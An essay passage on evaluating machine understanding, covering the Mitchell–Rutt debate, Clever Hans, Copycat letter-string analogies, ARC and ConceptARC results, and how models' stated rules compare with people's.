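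There is evidence against both assumptions. Exam boards write new questions every year, but these often resemble the old ones. The Yale Review essay mentions that GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021, and much worse on later ones. A professor at the Wharton business school gave ChatGPT a question from an MBA exam and thought its answer deserved an A+, but ChatGPT did badly when Mitchell reworded the problem with a different story.

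One failure on one question is weak evidence, especially since ChatGPT can answer the same question differently each time. Apple researchers later ran a similar test on a larger scale, adding irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit small. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the small kiwis still count. Every model they tested did substantially worse when the problems contained such details.

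All this makes an exam score weaker evidence of ability, but it doesn't show that the ability is missing. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, went further and argued that researchers should stop giving AI human tests and develop tests specifically for AI. In Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, however, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) proposed comparing AI with people across a range of cognitive abilities. That is more informative than a bar exam, but each test still needs to measure the same thing in AI and in people.

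Mitchell also complained that outsiders couldn't check OpenAI's results because they didn't have the exact exam material or full access to the model. Rutt suggested that the company change its name to Closed AI.

### Rutt's experiments

Rutt gave GPT-3.5 a vocabulary IQ test, which involves picking the two words closest in meaning from each list of five. It got 38 out of 45 right, which corresponds to an IQ of 119, higher than about 90% of people. He had half expected a perfect score, but the result seemed about right to him because the model had also written a competent but not brilliant essay comparing *Moby-Dick* with *Lord Jim*.

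Mitchell replied that a vocabulary test was an ideal task for a language model. Vocabulary correlates with general intelligence in people, but she doubted that the same was true of machines. The correlation in people probably arises in part because quick learners pick up more words from the same amount of reading. GPT-3.5 had trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so its large vocabulary is poor evidence that it learns quickly.

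Rutt also asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for the ten most prominent guests on his podcast. GPT-3.5 wrongly named eight plausible people, including Richard Dawkins, who had not been guests. GPT-4 got nine out of ten right, including Mitchell. Its only mistake was the physicist Geoffrey West, who had agreed to come on the show but didn't appear because he fell down a flight of stairs. This mostly tests recall rather than understanding, but it is good evidence for Rutt's optimism, because a fault that looked basic in GPT-3.5 had nearly disappeared in GPT-4.

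Rutt wondered whether a weaker model could correct itself. He suggested asking the same question in many different wordings, or asking many different models, and counting how often each name came up. He guessed that the false answers would vary more than the true ones. If a real guest appears in 20% of the lists and a particular false one in 10%, the expected counts in eight lists are 1.6 and 0.8, too close to tell apart. In 100 lists they are 20 and 10, and chance would usually move each by only three or four. Rutt had tried about eight wordings, which he said wasn't enough.

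Mitchell pointed out that the method works only if the model associates her with the show more strongly than it does Dawkins. Otherwise, asking more often will only make the wrong answer look more certain. Both were right. Google researchers had found in 2022 that taking the most common of many answers helped a lot with arithmetic, where mistakes tend to differ. It doesn't help when a model keeps making the same mistake.

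Rutt came from a family of police officers, who had told him that liars give themselves away by how they talk. He said a language model doesn't detect its own errors, so its inventions sound just like its facts. Mitchell agreed and didn't see how a model could tell the difference. Their view was too pessimistic, since researchers at Anthropic had found in 2022 that large models could estimate fairly well which of their own answers were right. Chatbots still state false things with confidence, though.

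Rutt's best idea was the blind comparison of legal briefs. It largely avoids Mitchell's objection to exams because it directly tests work that lawyers do. But Mitchell wanted a human editor because the models made unpredictable errors, and three months later a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm over a brief containing cases that ChatGPT had made up. Average grades could hide this problem. A model that writes 95 excellent briefs and invents cases in five others might beat the junior lawyers overall and still be unsafe to use without checking.

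If much of human thought is prediction, as Rutt provocatively suggested, then "it only predicts the next word" isn't a good argument against machine understanding. But Mitchell thought evolution had shaped people's predictions for other purposes, so people's internal representations might be very different from a language model's. She also pointed out that she remembered talking to Rutt two years earlier, while the models had no such memory of past events. Developers have since partly filled this gap by giving chatbots ways to store information from earlier conversations. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) still included this kind of memory among the abilities that AI tests mostly fail to measure.

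### Clever Hans and the six principles

In 1904 a German commission examined Clever Hans, a horse who answered arithmetic questions by tapping his hoof. It ruled out tricks by his trainer, because Hans could perform when the trainer was away, and concluded that his abilities were genuine. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then found that Hans failed if he couldn't see the questioner's face, or if the questioner didn't know the answer. Questioners unconsciously changed their expression when he reached the right number, and Hans had learned to stop tapping when they did.

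Mitchell told this story in a lecture at a machine learning conference in December 2025, which she wrote up as *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. She thought AI researchers should learn from people who study animals and babies, who also can't assume that their subjects think like adult humans. She proposed six principles. Researchers should watch for their own tendency to see human qualities in other things, and should run control experiments to rule out other explanations. They should vary the questions, and try to find out how the system gets its answers. They should distinguish performance from competence. They should also study the errors and publish results that disappoint them.

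The control experiments are probably the most useful of these. Mitchell told Quanta Magazine about an AI system that was good at answering questions about scientific diagrams. When someone gave it the questions without the diagrams, it could still answer them. It had been getting the answers from the wording, much as Hans got them from the questioners' faces.

Performance is what a system does on a given test, and competence is the underlying ability. A student who has memorised a solution can perform well without being competent. A test can also miss competence that is there. The psychologist Jean Piaget thought babies under about nine months didn't know that hidden objects still exist, because they don't search for them. Many later researchers think babies do know, but forget to search or can't coordinate the movements. A badly designed test can likewise fail to bring out a language model's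 ability. This weakens Mitchell's MBA example a little, since the new wording might have confused ChatGPT about a problem it could solve.

Psychology also shows how slow this kind of work can be. A 2007 study found that babies preferred a puppet that helped another one up a hill to a puppet that pushed it down. In 2012 another group suggested that the babies just liked the way the climbing puppet bounced when it reached the top. The original researchers disagreed, and in 2024 a study across 37 laboratories found no clear preference. That was 17 years after the first study, and an AI model is out of date in one year. But language models are faster to test than babies, because researchers can run a thousand tests in an afternoon.

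By July 2026 Mitchell no longer thought there was a single thing called real understanding. She told Quanta Magazine that a philosopher had recently given a talk listing 25 types of it. Her own group was studying cases in which a model understands something in one way but not in another. For example, a chatbot can write a beautiful, coherent short story but often fails in odd ways when someone asks it about the story. She suggested that deep understanding might mean understanding along many dimensions. This is easier to test than her 2020 definition, because each dimension can have its own experiment. It also means that a model can understand a great deal without understanding as people do, which is close to what the more careful optimists had been saying.

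### Easy questions, asked more than once

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test from Google researchers, came close to what Mitchell had asked for. It has 544 questions that are easy for people, in groups of four close variants. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers gave each question to a model several times and measured how often it got every repeat and variant right.

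The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, they averaged 86%, and the best scored 92%. Independent errors alone can produce a drop like this. A model that is right 97% of the time will get four answers in a row right only 0.97⁴, or 89%, of the time, and will complete a 20-step task without an error only 54% of the time. Small error rates therefore matter a great deal when a model is left to work alone, which supports Mitchell's insistence on a human editor.

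The test also supports her claim that machines' abilities are uneven. Models that can do research mathematics still miscount coffee mugs, a mistake nobody would expect from a human mathematician. As she had warned, a single score would have hidden most of this inconsistency.

But the results also support Rutt's view. The researchers kept only easy questions that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries, and the best models still got nearly all of them right. Given several attempts, they got at least one right answer in every group, so in Mitchell's terms they seem to have the competence but don't always perform. Problems with seeing caused 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text. These errors don't necessarily show a lack of understanding, since a model could miss the steam on a mug and still know what steam is.

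People also make mistakes on easy questions. On SimpleBench, a set of everyday reasoning and trick questions, nine people without special training averaged 83.7%. Its makers used to say this was better than any model they had tested, but they have since crossed out that claim.

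## Abstraction and analogy, from letter strings to ARC

Mitchell thought AI lacked the ability to make analogies, which she had been working on since graduate school. In her view, people cope with unfamiliar situations by noticing that they share a structure with familiar ones and carrying over what they know. On The Jim Rutt Show in 2020, she gave the example of walking a dog. Someone who knows what that looks like will also recognise a person walking ten dogs, or riding a bicycle with a dog on a lead. A program that has learned to find a person, a lead and a dog in a picture may miss these variations.

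Rutt had come to the same problem through chess. He said the greatest chess master may have played 50,000 games, while AlphaZero needed many millions, so people must be bringing in knowledge from elsewhere. AI researchers call this transfer. Mitchell said transfer was another word for analogy, and that analogy was how AI would handle the long tail of unusual events that caused problems for self-driving cars.

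Analogy depends on abstraction, because you have to ignore most details to see what two situations have in common. Mitchell described a scene from the film *Searching for Bobby Fischer* in which a teacher sweeps the pieces off a chessboard and tells a boy to put them back. The boy can do it because he remembers a few familiar configurations rather than the square each piece stood on.

### Copycat

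Hofstadter invented letter puzzles for studying analogy, and Mitchell wrote Copycat to solve them. If abc changes to abd, what does ijk change to? Most people say ijl, because the last letter changed to the next one in the alphabet. Applying the same rule literally to iijjkk gives iijjkl, but most people say iijjll. They see three pairs and change the last pair, so they apply the rule to a group of letters instead of a single letter. Mitchell calls this a conceptual slippage.

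The puzzle gets harder with xyz, since nothing comes after z. One elegant answer is wyz. The string abc starts at the beginning of the alphabet and xyz finishes at the end, so you can treat xyz as a mirror image of abc. You then make two slippages at once, changing the first letter instead of the last and replacing it with the letter before it instead of the one after.

Copycat kept the strings in a workspace, where many tiny programs called codelets each looked for one thing, such as two equal neighbours. Copycat picked the next codelet at random, but favoured urgent ones. A separate network held concepts such as "successor", "group" and "opposite". When a codelet found the two i's in iijjkk, the concept of sameness became more active, and Copycat ran more codelets that looked for equal pairs. Active concepts also made certain slippages easier, such as the one from letter to group. A number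 called the temperature measured how badly the structures found so far fitted together. When it was high, Copycat chose almost at random, and as it fell, Copycat relied more on the structures it had already found.

Because of this randomness, Copycat could give different answers to the same puzzle. For xyz it produced xyd more often than wyz, but its final temperature tended to be lower for wyz, so wyz was the better answer by the program's own measure. Copycat was a theory of how a mind picks the right concepts for a situation, but Mitchell had supplied all the concepts by hand, so it did not explain how a mind acquires them.

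### Language models and altered alphabets

In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or beat people on letter-string puzzles, though it wasn't built for them. Martha Lewis and Mitchell suspected that this result depended on the ordinary alphabet, which was common in GPT-3's training data. In 2024 they gave people and GPT models puzzles with altered alphabets, with each altered alphabet written out in the question.

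Suppose b and u swap places, so that the alphabet begins a, u, c, d and later runs s, t, b, v. If auc changes to aud, then stb should change to stv. Someone who relies on the usual alphabet will say stc. People did nearly as well with altered alphabets as with the normal one, but the GPT models, including GPT-4, did much worse. Lewis and Mitchell had checked that the models could usually name the next letter in an altered alphabet, so the models had at least followed the instructions.

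Webb and colleagues replied that these puzzles also required the models to keep track of positions in an unfamiliar list, and that the models were bad at counting. When they let a version of GPT-4 write and run code, it did about as well as people. This is a good reply, because a model that counts badly may still be good at analogy. But people managed without code, and the original claim was about GPT-3 working alone. All these models are now several generations old, and current ones write out long reasoning before they answer, which lets them count step by step.

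### An ARC puzzle

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019. It has 1,000 handmade puzzles, each showing a few coloured grids before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet wanted the puzzles to need only the kind of knowledge small children have, about objects, numbers and simple shapes. Here is a tiny puzzle of this type, with grids only one cell high:

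| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Example | blue, red, green | red |
| Example | yellow, yellow, orange, yellow, yellow | orange |
| Test | red, blue, green | ? |

Most people would answer blue, the colour in the middle. Language models usually get the grids as text, with a number for each colour. The examples become 1 2 3 → 2 and 4 4 7 4 4 → 7, and the test is 2 1 3. A different rule also fits both examples: the answer is the number that occurs least often, or the second smallest of them if several tie. On the test this gives 2, or red, which is wrong. A solver given numbers can put them in order, even though they are only labels for colours.

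In *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023) tried to make such accidents easier to detect. They chose 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" and "same and different", and wrote ten easy puzzles for each, with three test grids per puzzle. A system that really has a concept should be able to apply it in all ten. People got about 91% of the grids right within three tries. Later that year, in *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*, Mitchell and two colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 more detailed instructions, but it still got only about 33% right. A version that could see pictures did worse, solving about a quarter of the simplest puzzles. They concluded that a large gap remained between people and AI in basic abstract reasoning, which was true of GPT-4 but did not stay true for long.

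### Grading the rules

By 2025 the best models were getting as many ConceptARC grids right as people did. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), including Mitchell, tested whether the models were using the intended concepts. They asked OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to give both the grid and the rule behind it, then graded the rules by hand. An intended rule used the puzzle's concept, an unintended rule fitted the examples in some other way, and a wrong rule didn't fit them. For comparison, they also graded rules that people had written in the 2023 study. They counted only people's first tries, which is why the human score is lower here.

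The table shows the share of grids that the models and the people each got right, and the grades of their rules for the correct answers only. The models received the grids as text and could run Python code, while the people saw pictures.

| | Right grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Wrong rule | Unclear or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
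| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

o3 did slightly better than people, but about 27% of its right answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% for people. The last column weakens this comparison, because nearly a fifth of the human rules were missing or too unclear to grade. If all of those people had used bad rules, the human figure would be about 26%. That is unlikely, since people often explain good ideas unclearly, but the true gap could be a good deal smaller than 20 points. The wording of the rules does support the researchers, since people mentioned objects and shapes far more often than the models did, while the models wrote more about cells, rows and values.

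Some of the shortcuts were ingenious. In a puzzle about removing the top and bottom objects, Gemini sorted the shapes by size, broke ties using the colour numbers and removed the first two. This fitted the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test. For a real puzzle about the middle colour, Claude used the rule about the second-smallest rare number and happened to get it right. In another, it had to find the bottom shape in a stack of overlapping ones, and picked the colour that filled the smallest share of its surrounding rectangle, since shapes at the bottom tend to be partly covered.

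With pictures, the models had nearly the opposite problem, because they sometimes found the intended rule but produced the wrong grid. o3 got only 5.6% of the grids right without Python and 29.2% with it, because it could use image-processing code to read the picture. It stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles. Gemini got 5.8% of the grids right and stated the intended rule for 23.5%. The models often misjudged the size of a grid or put an object slightly out of place. Scores alone therefore overestimated the models' ability to abstract in text and underestimated it in pictures.

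Beger and colleagues found that a model's grid matched its stated rule more than 90% of the time, even when both were wrong, which is some evidence that the rule reflects how the model got its answer. The grading was fairly reliable, with pairs of graders agreeing on about 85% of the rules. But when the researchers ran the same puzzles three times, each model's rule got the same grade all three times in only about 55% of cases. The results therefore describe tendencies, since a model that used a shortcut on one try may have found the concept on the next.

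The comparison was also a little unfair to the models. People saw pictures, and nobody has tested whether they too would find number tricks if they were given lists of numbers. I suspect many would.

The instructions didn't mention objects either, and different wording might have brought out more of the intended rules. Without Python, Claude scored 60.2% under strict marking, but 72.5% if you also accept correct grids in the wrong format.

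Training also complicates the results, because ConceptARC has been public since 2023 and OpenAI trained o3 on ARC puzzles. To see how much the familiar format mattered, the researchers replaced the ten numbers with symbols such as ! and ? and tested a newer model, GPT-5.2. Its score on the original ARC fell from about 79% to about 65%. A solver working with objects shouldn't lose that much, because the colours and shapes hadn't changed, though symbols may be slightly awkward for a language model. Still, GPT-5.2 solved most of the puzzles in a notation it had probably never seen used for them.

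Whether an unintended rule counts as a failure depends on what you want. A few examples never fully determine a rule, and the researchers didn't call these rules incorrect. They accepted that non-human patterns can be useful in science, as with AlphaFold. But the percentages in the paper imply that o3's intended rules led to the right grid about 96% of the time and its unintended ones only about 55%, partly because the answer key follows the intended rule. Finding the intended rule also matters in practice, since someone who shows an assistant three examples has a particular rule in mind.

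### From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra

Before 2024, the best programs solved about a third of ARC's private test puzzles. In December 2024, o3 scored 75.7% on a similar set, and 87.5% when it could use far more computing power. Chollet called this a genuine breakthrough. With the extra computing power, o3 tried each puzzle 1,024 times and gave the most common answer, at an estimated cost of thousands of dollars per puzzle. A person would solve one for about $5, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*.

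Mitchell called the result amazing in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, which she published the next day. But she had liked ARC because solving it was supposed to take little training on such puzzles and little computing power, and o3 had used a lot of both. She wanted to know whether o3 could solve variations on the puzzles and use the same concepts outside ARC.

Chollet's group renamed the original test ARC-AGI-1 and in 2025 released a harder one, ARC-AGI-2. People averaged 60% on the new test and o3 scored about 3%, according to the forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize's results in Zvi Mowshowitz's "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb".

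ARC-AGI-3 replaced the static puzzles with 135 small interactive games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that players aren't told the rules or the goal, so they have to experiment. The designers also wanted to compare how many actions people and AI need, the issue behind Rutt's complaint about AlphaZero. When the test came out in March 2026, people could solve every game, while the leading models scored under 1%. Eight months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. The gap shows how much scores depend on the software around a model, but even 70.3% is an enormous improvement.

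These results refute the idea that language models can solve only puzzles like those they have already seen. They are also hard to reconcile with what Mitchell told Riley (2026) that same March in *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*. She said that dealing with novelty takes world models and analogy, and that she didn't think language models had that capacity yet. A system that works out the goal of an unfamiliar game by experimenting has surely built some kind of model of it.

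Riley introduced the interview by saying that both of them used to like ARC and now had mixed feelings about it. Mitchell had already warned in her response to o3 that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. AI companies now routinely quote ARC scores when they launch a model, so they have a strong reason to train for this kind of puzzle. High scores don't measure how well the same models would recognise a shared structure in, say, two legal disputes.

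### Using the same rule in other ways

Mitchell's group has since tested some of the variations she asked for. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) took 400 puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 and gave five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, five other tasks based on each puzzle's rule. The models had to write a program for the rule, judge whether new examples followed it, invent an example, repair a broken one and work backwards from an answer to a starting grid. The three strongest models on the usual test solved 84% to 89% of the puzzles, but the best model passed all five other tasks on about 58%. On 50 new puzzles, no model scored above 8%.

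Passing five tests is harder than passing one. The researchers also mostly ran the models on low reasoning settings. They didn't measure how many people could do all five jobs, and most people can't write a program at all. When a model had written a correct program, its wrong answers elsewhere agreed with that program only 21% of the time. A low figure is expected, because a wrong answer will nearly always disagree with a correct program. The more useful finding is that a model can write down the right rule and still fail to apply it, much as the models in the picture tests did.

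Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) checked consistency more directly in *ConceptARC at Scale*. They generated 100 new puzzles for each of ConceptARC's 16 concepts, with ten test grids per puzzle, and gave them to models whose weights anyone can download. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23%. If its errors were spread evenly at random, it would have solved all ten in about 1%, so it seems to grasp some rules firmly and many others only loosely. It was good at finding the centre of things and bad at comparing and ordering them. Qwen3.5-27B is fairly small, and the leading models would presumably do better.

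The researchers also looked at the numbers inside Qwen while it read the examples. If it had formed abstractions, puzzles that shared one should produce similar numbers, even when the grids looked different. They measured how often two puzzles with the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, produced more similar numbers than two with different operations. In the middle layers this happened 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and 72% of the time when they compared only puzzles that looked alike. The result was weaker, at 64.5%, for puzzles that shared one of ConceptARC's concepts, such as "inside and outside". Qwen had apparently formed general ideas of what to do to an object, though the researchers haven't yet shown that it uses them to reach its answers. They suggest changing those numbers to see whether the answers change too, as Li's team did with the Othello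 network.
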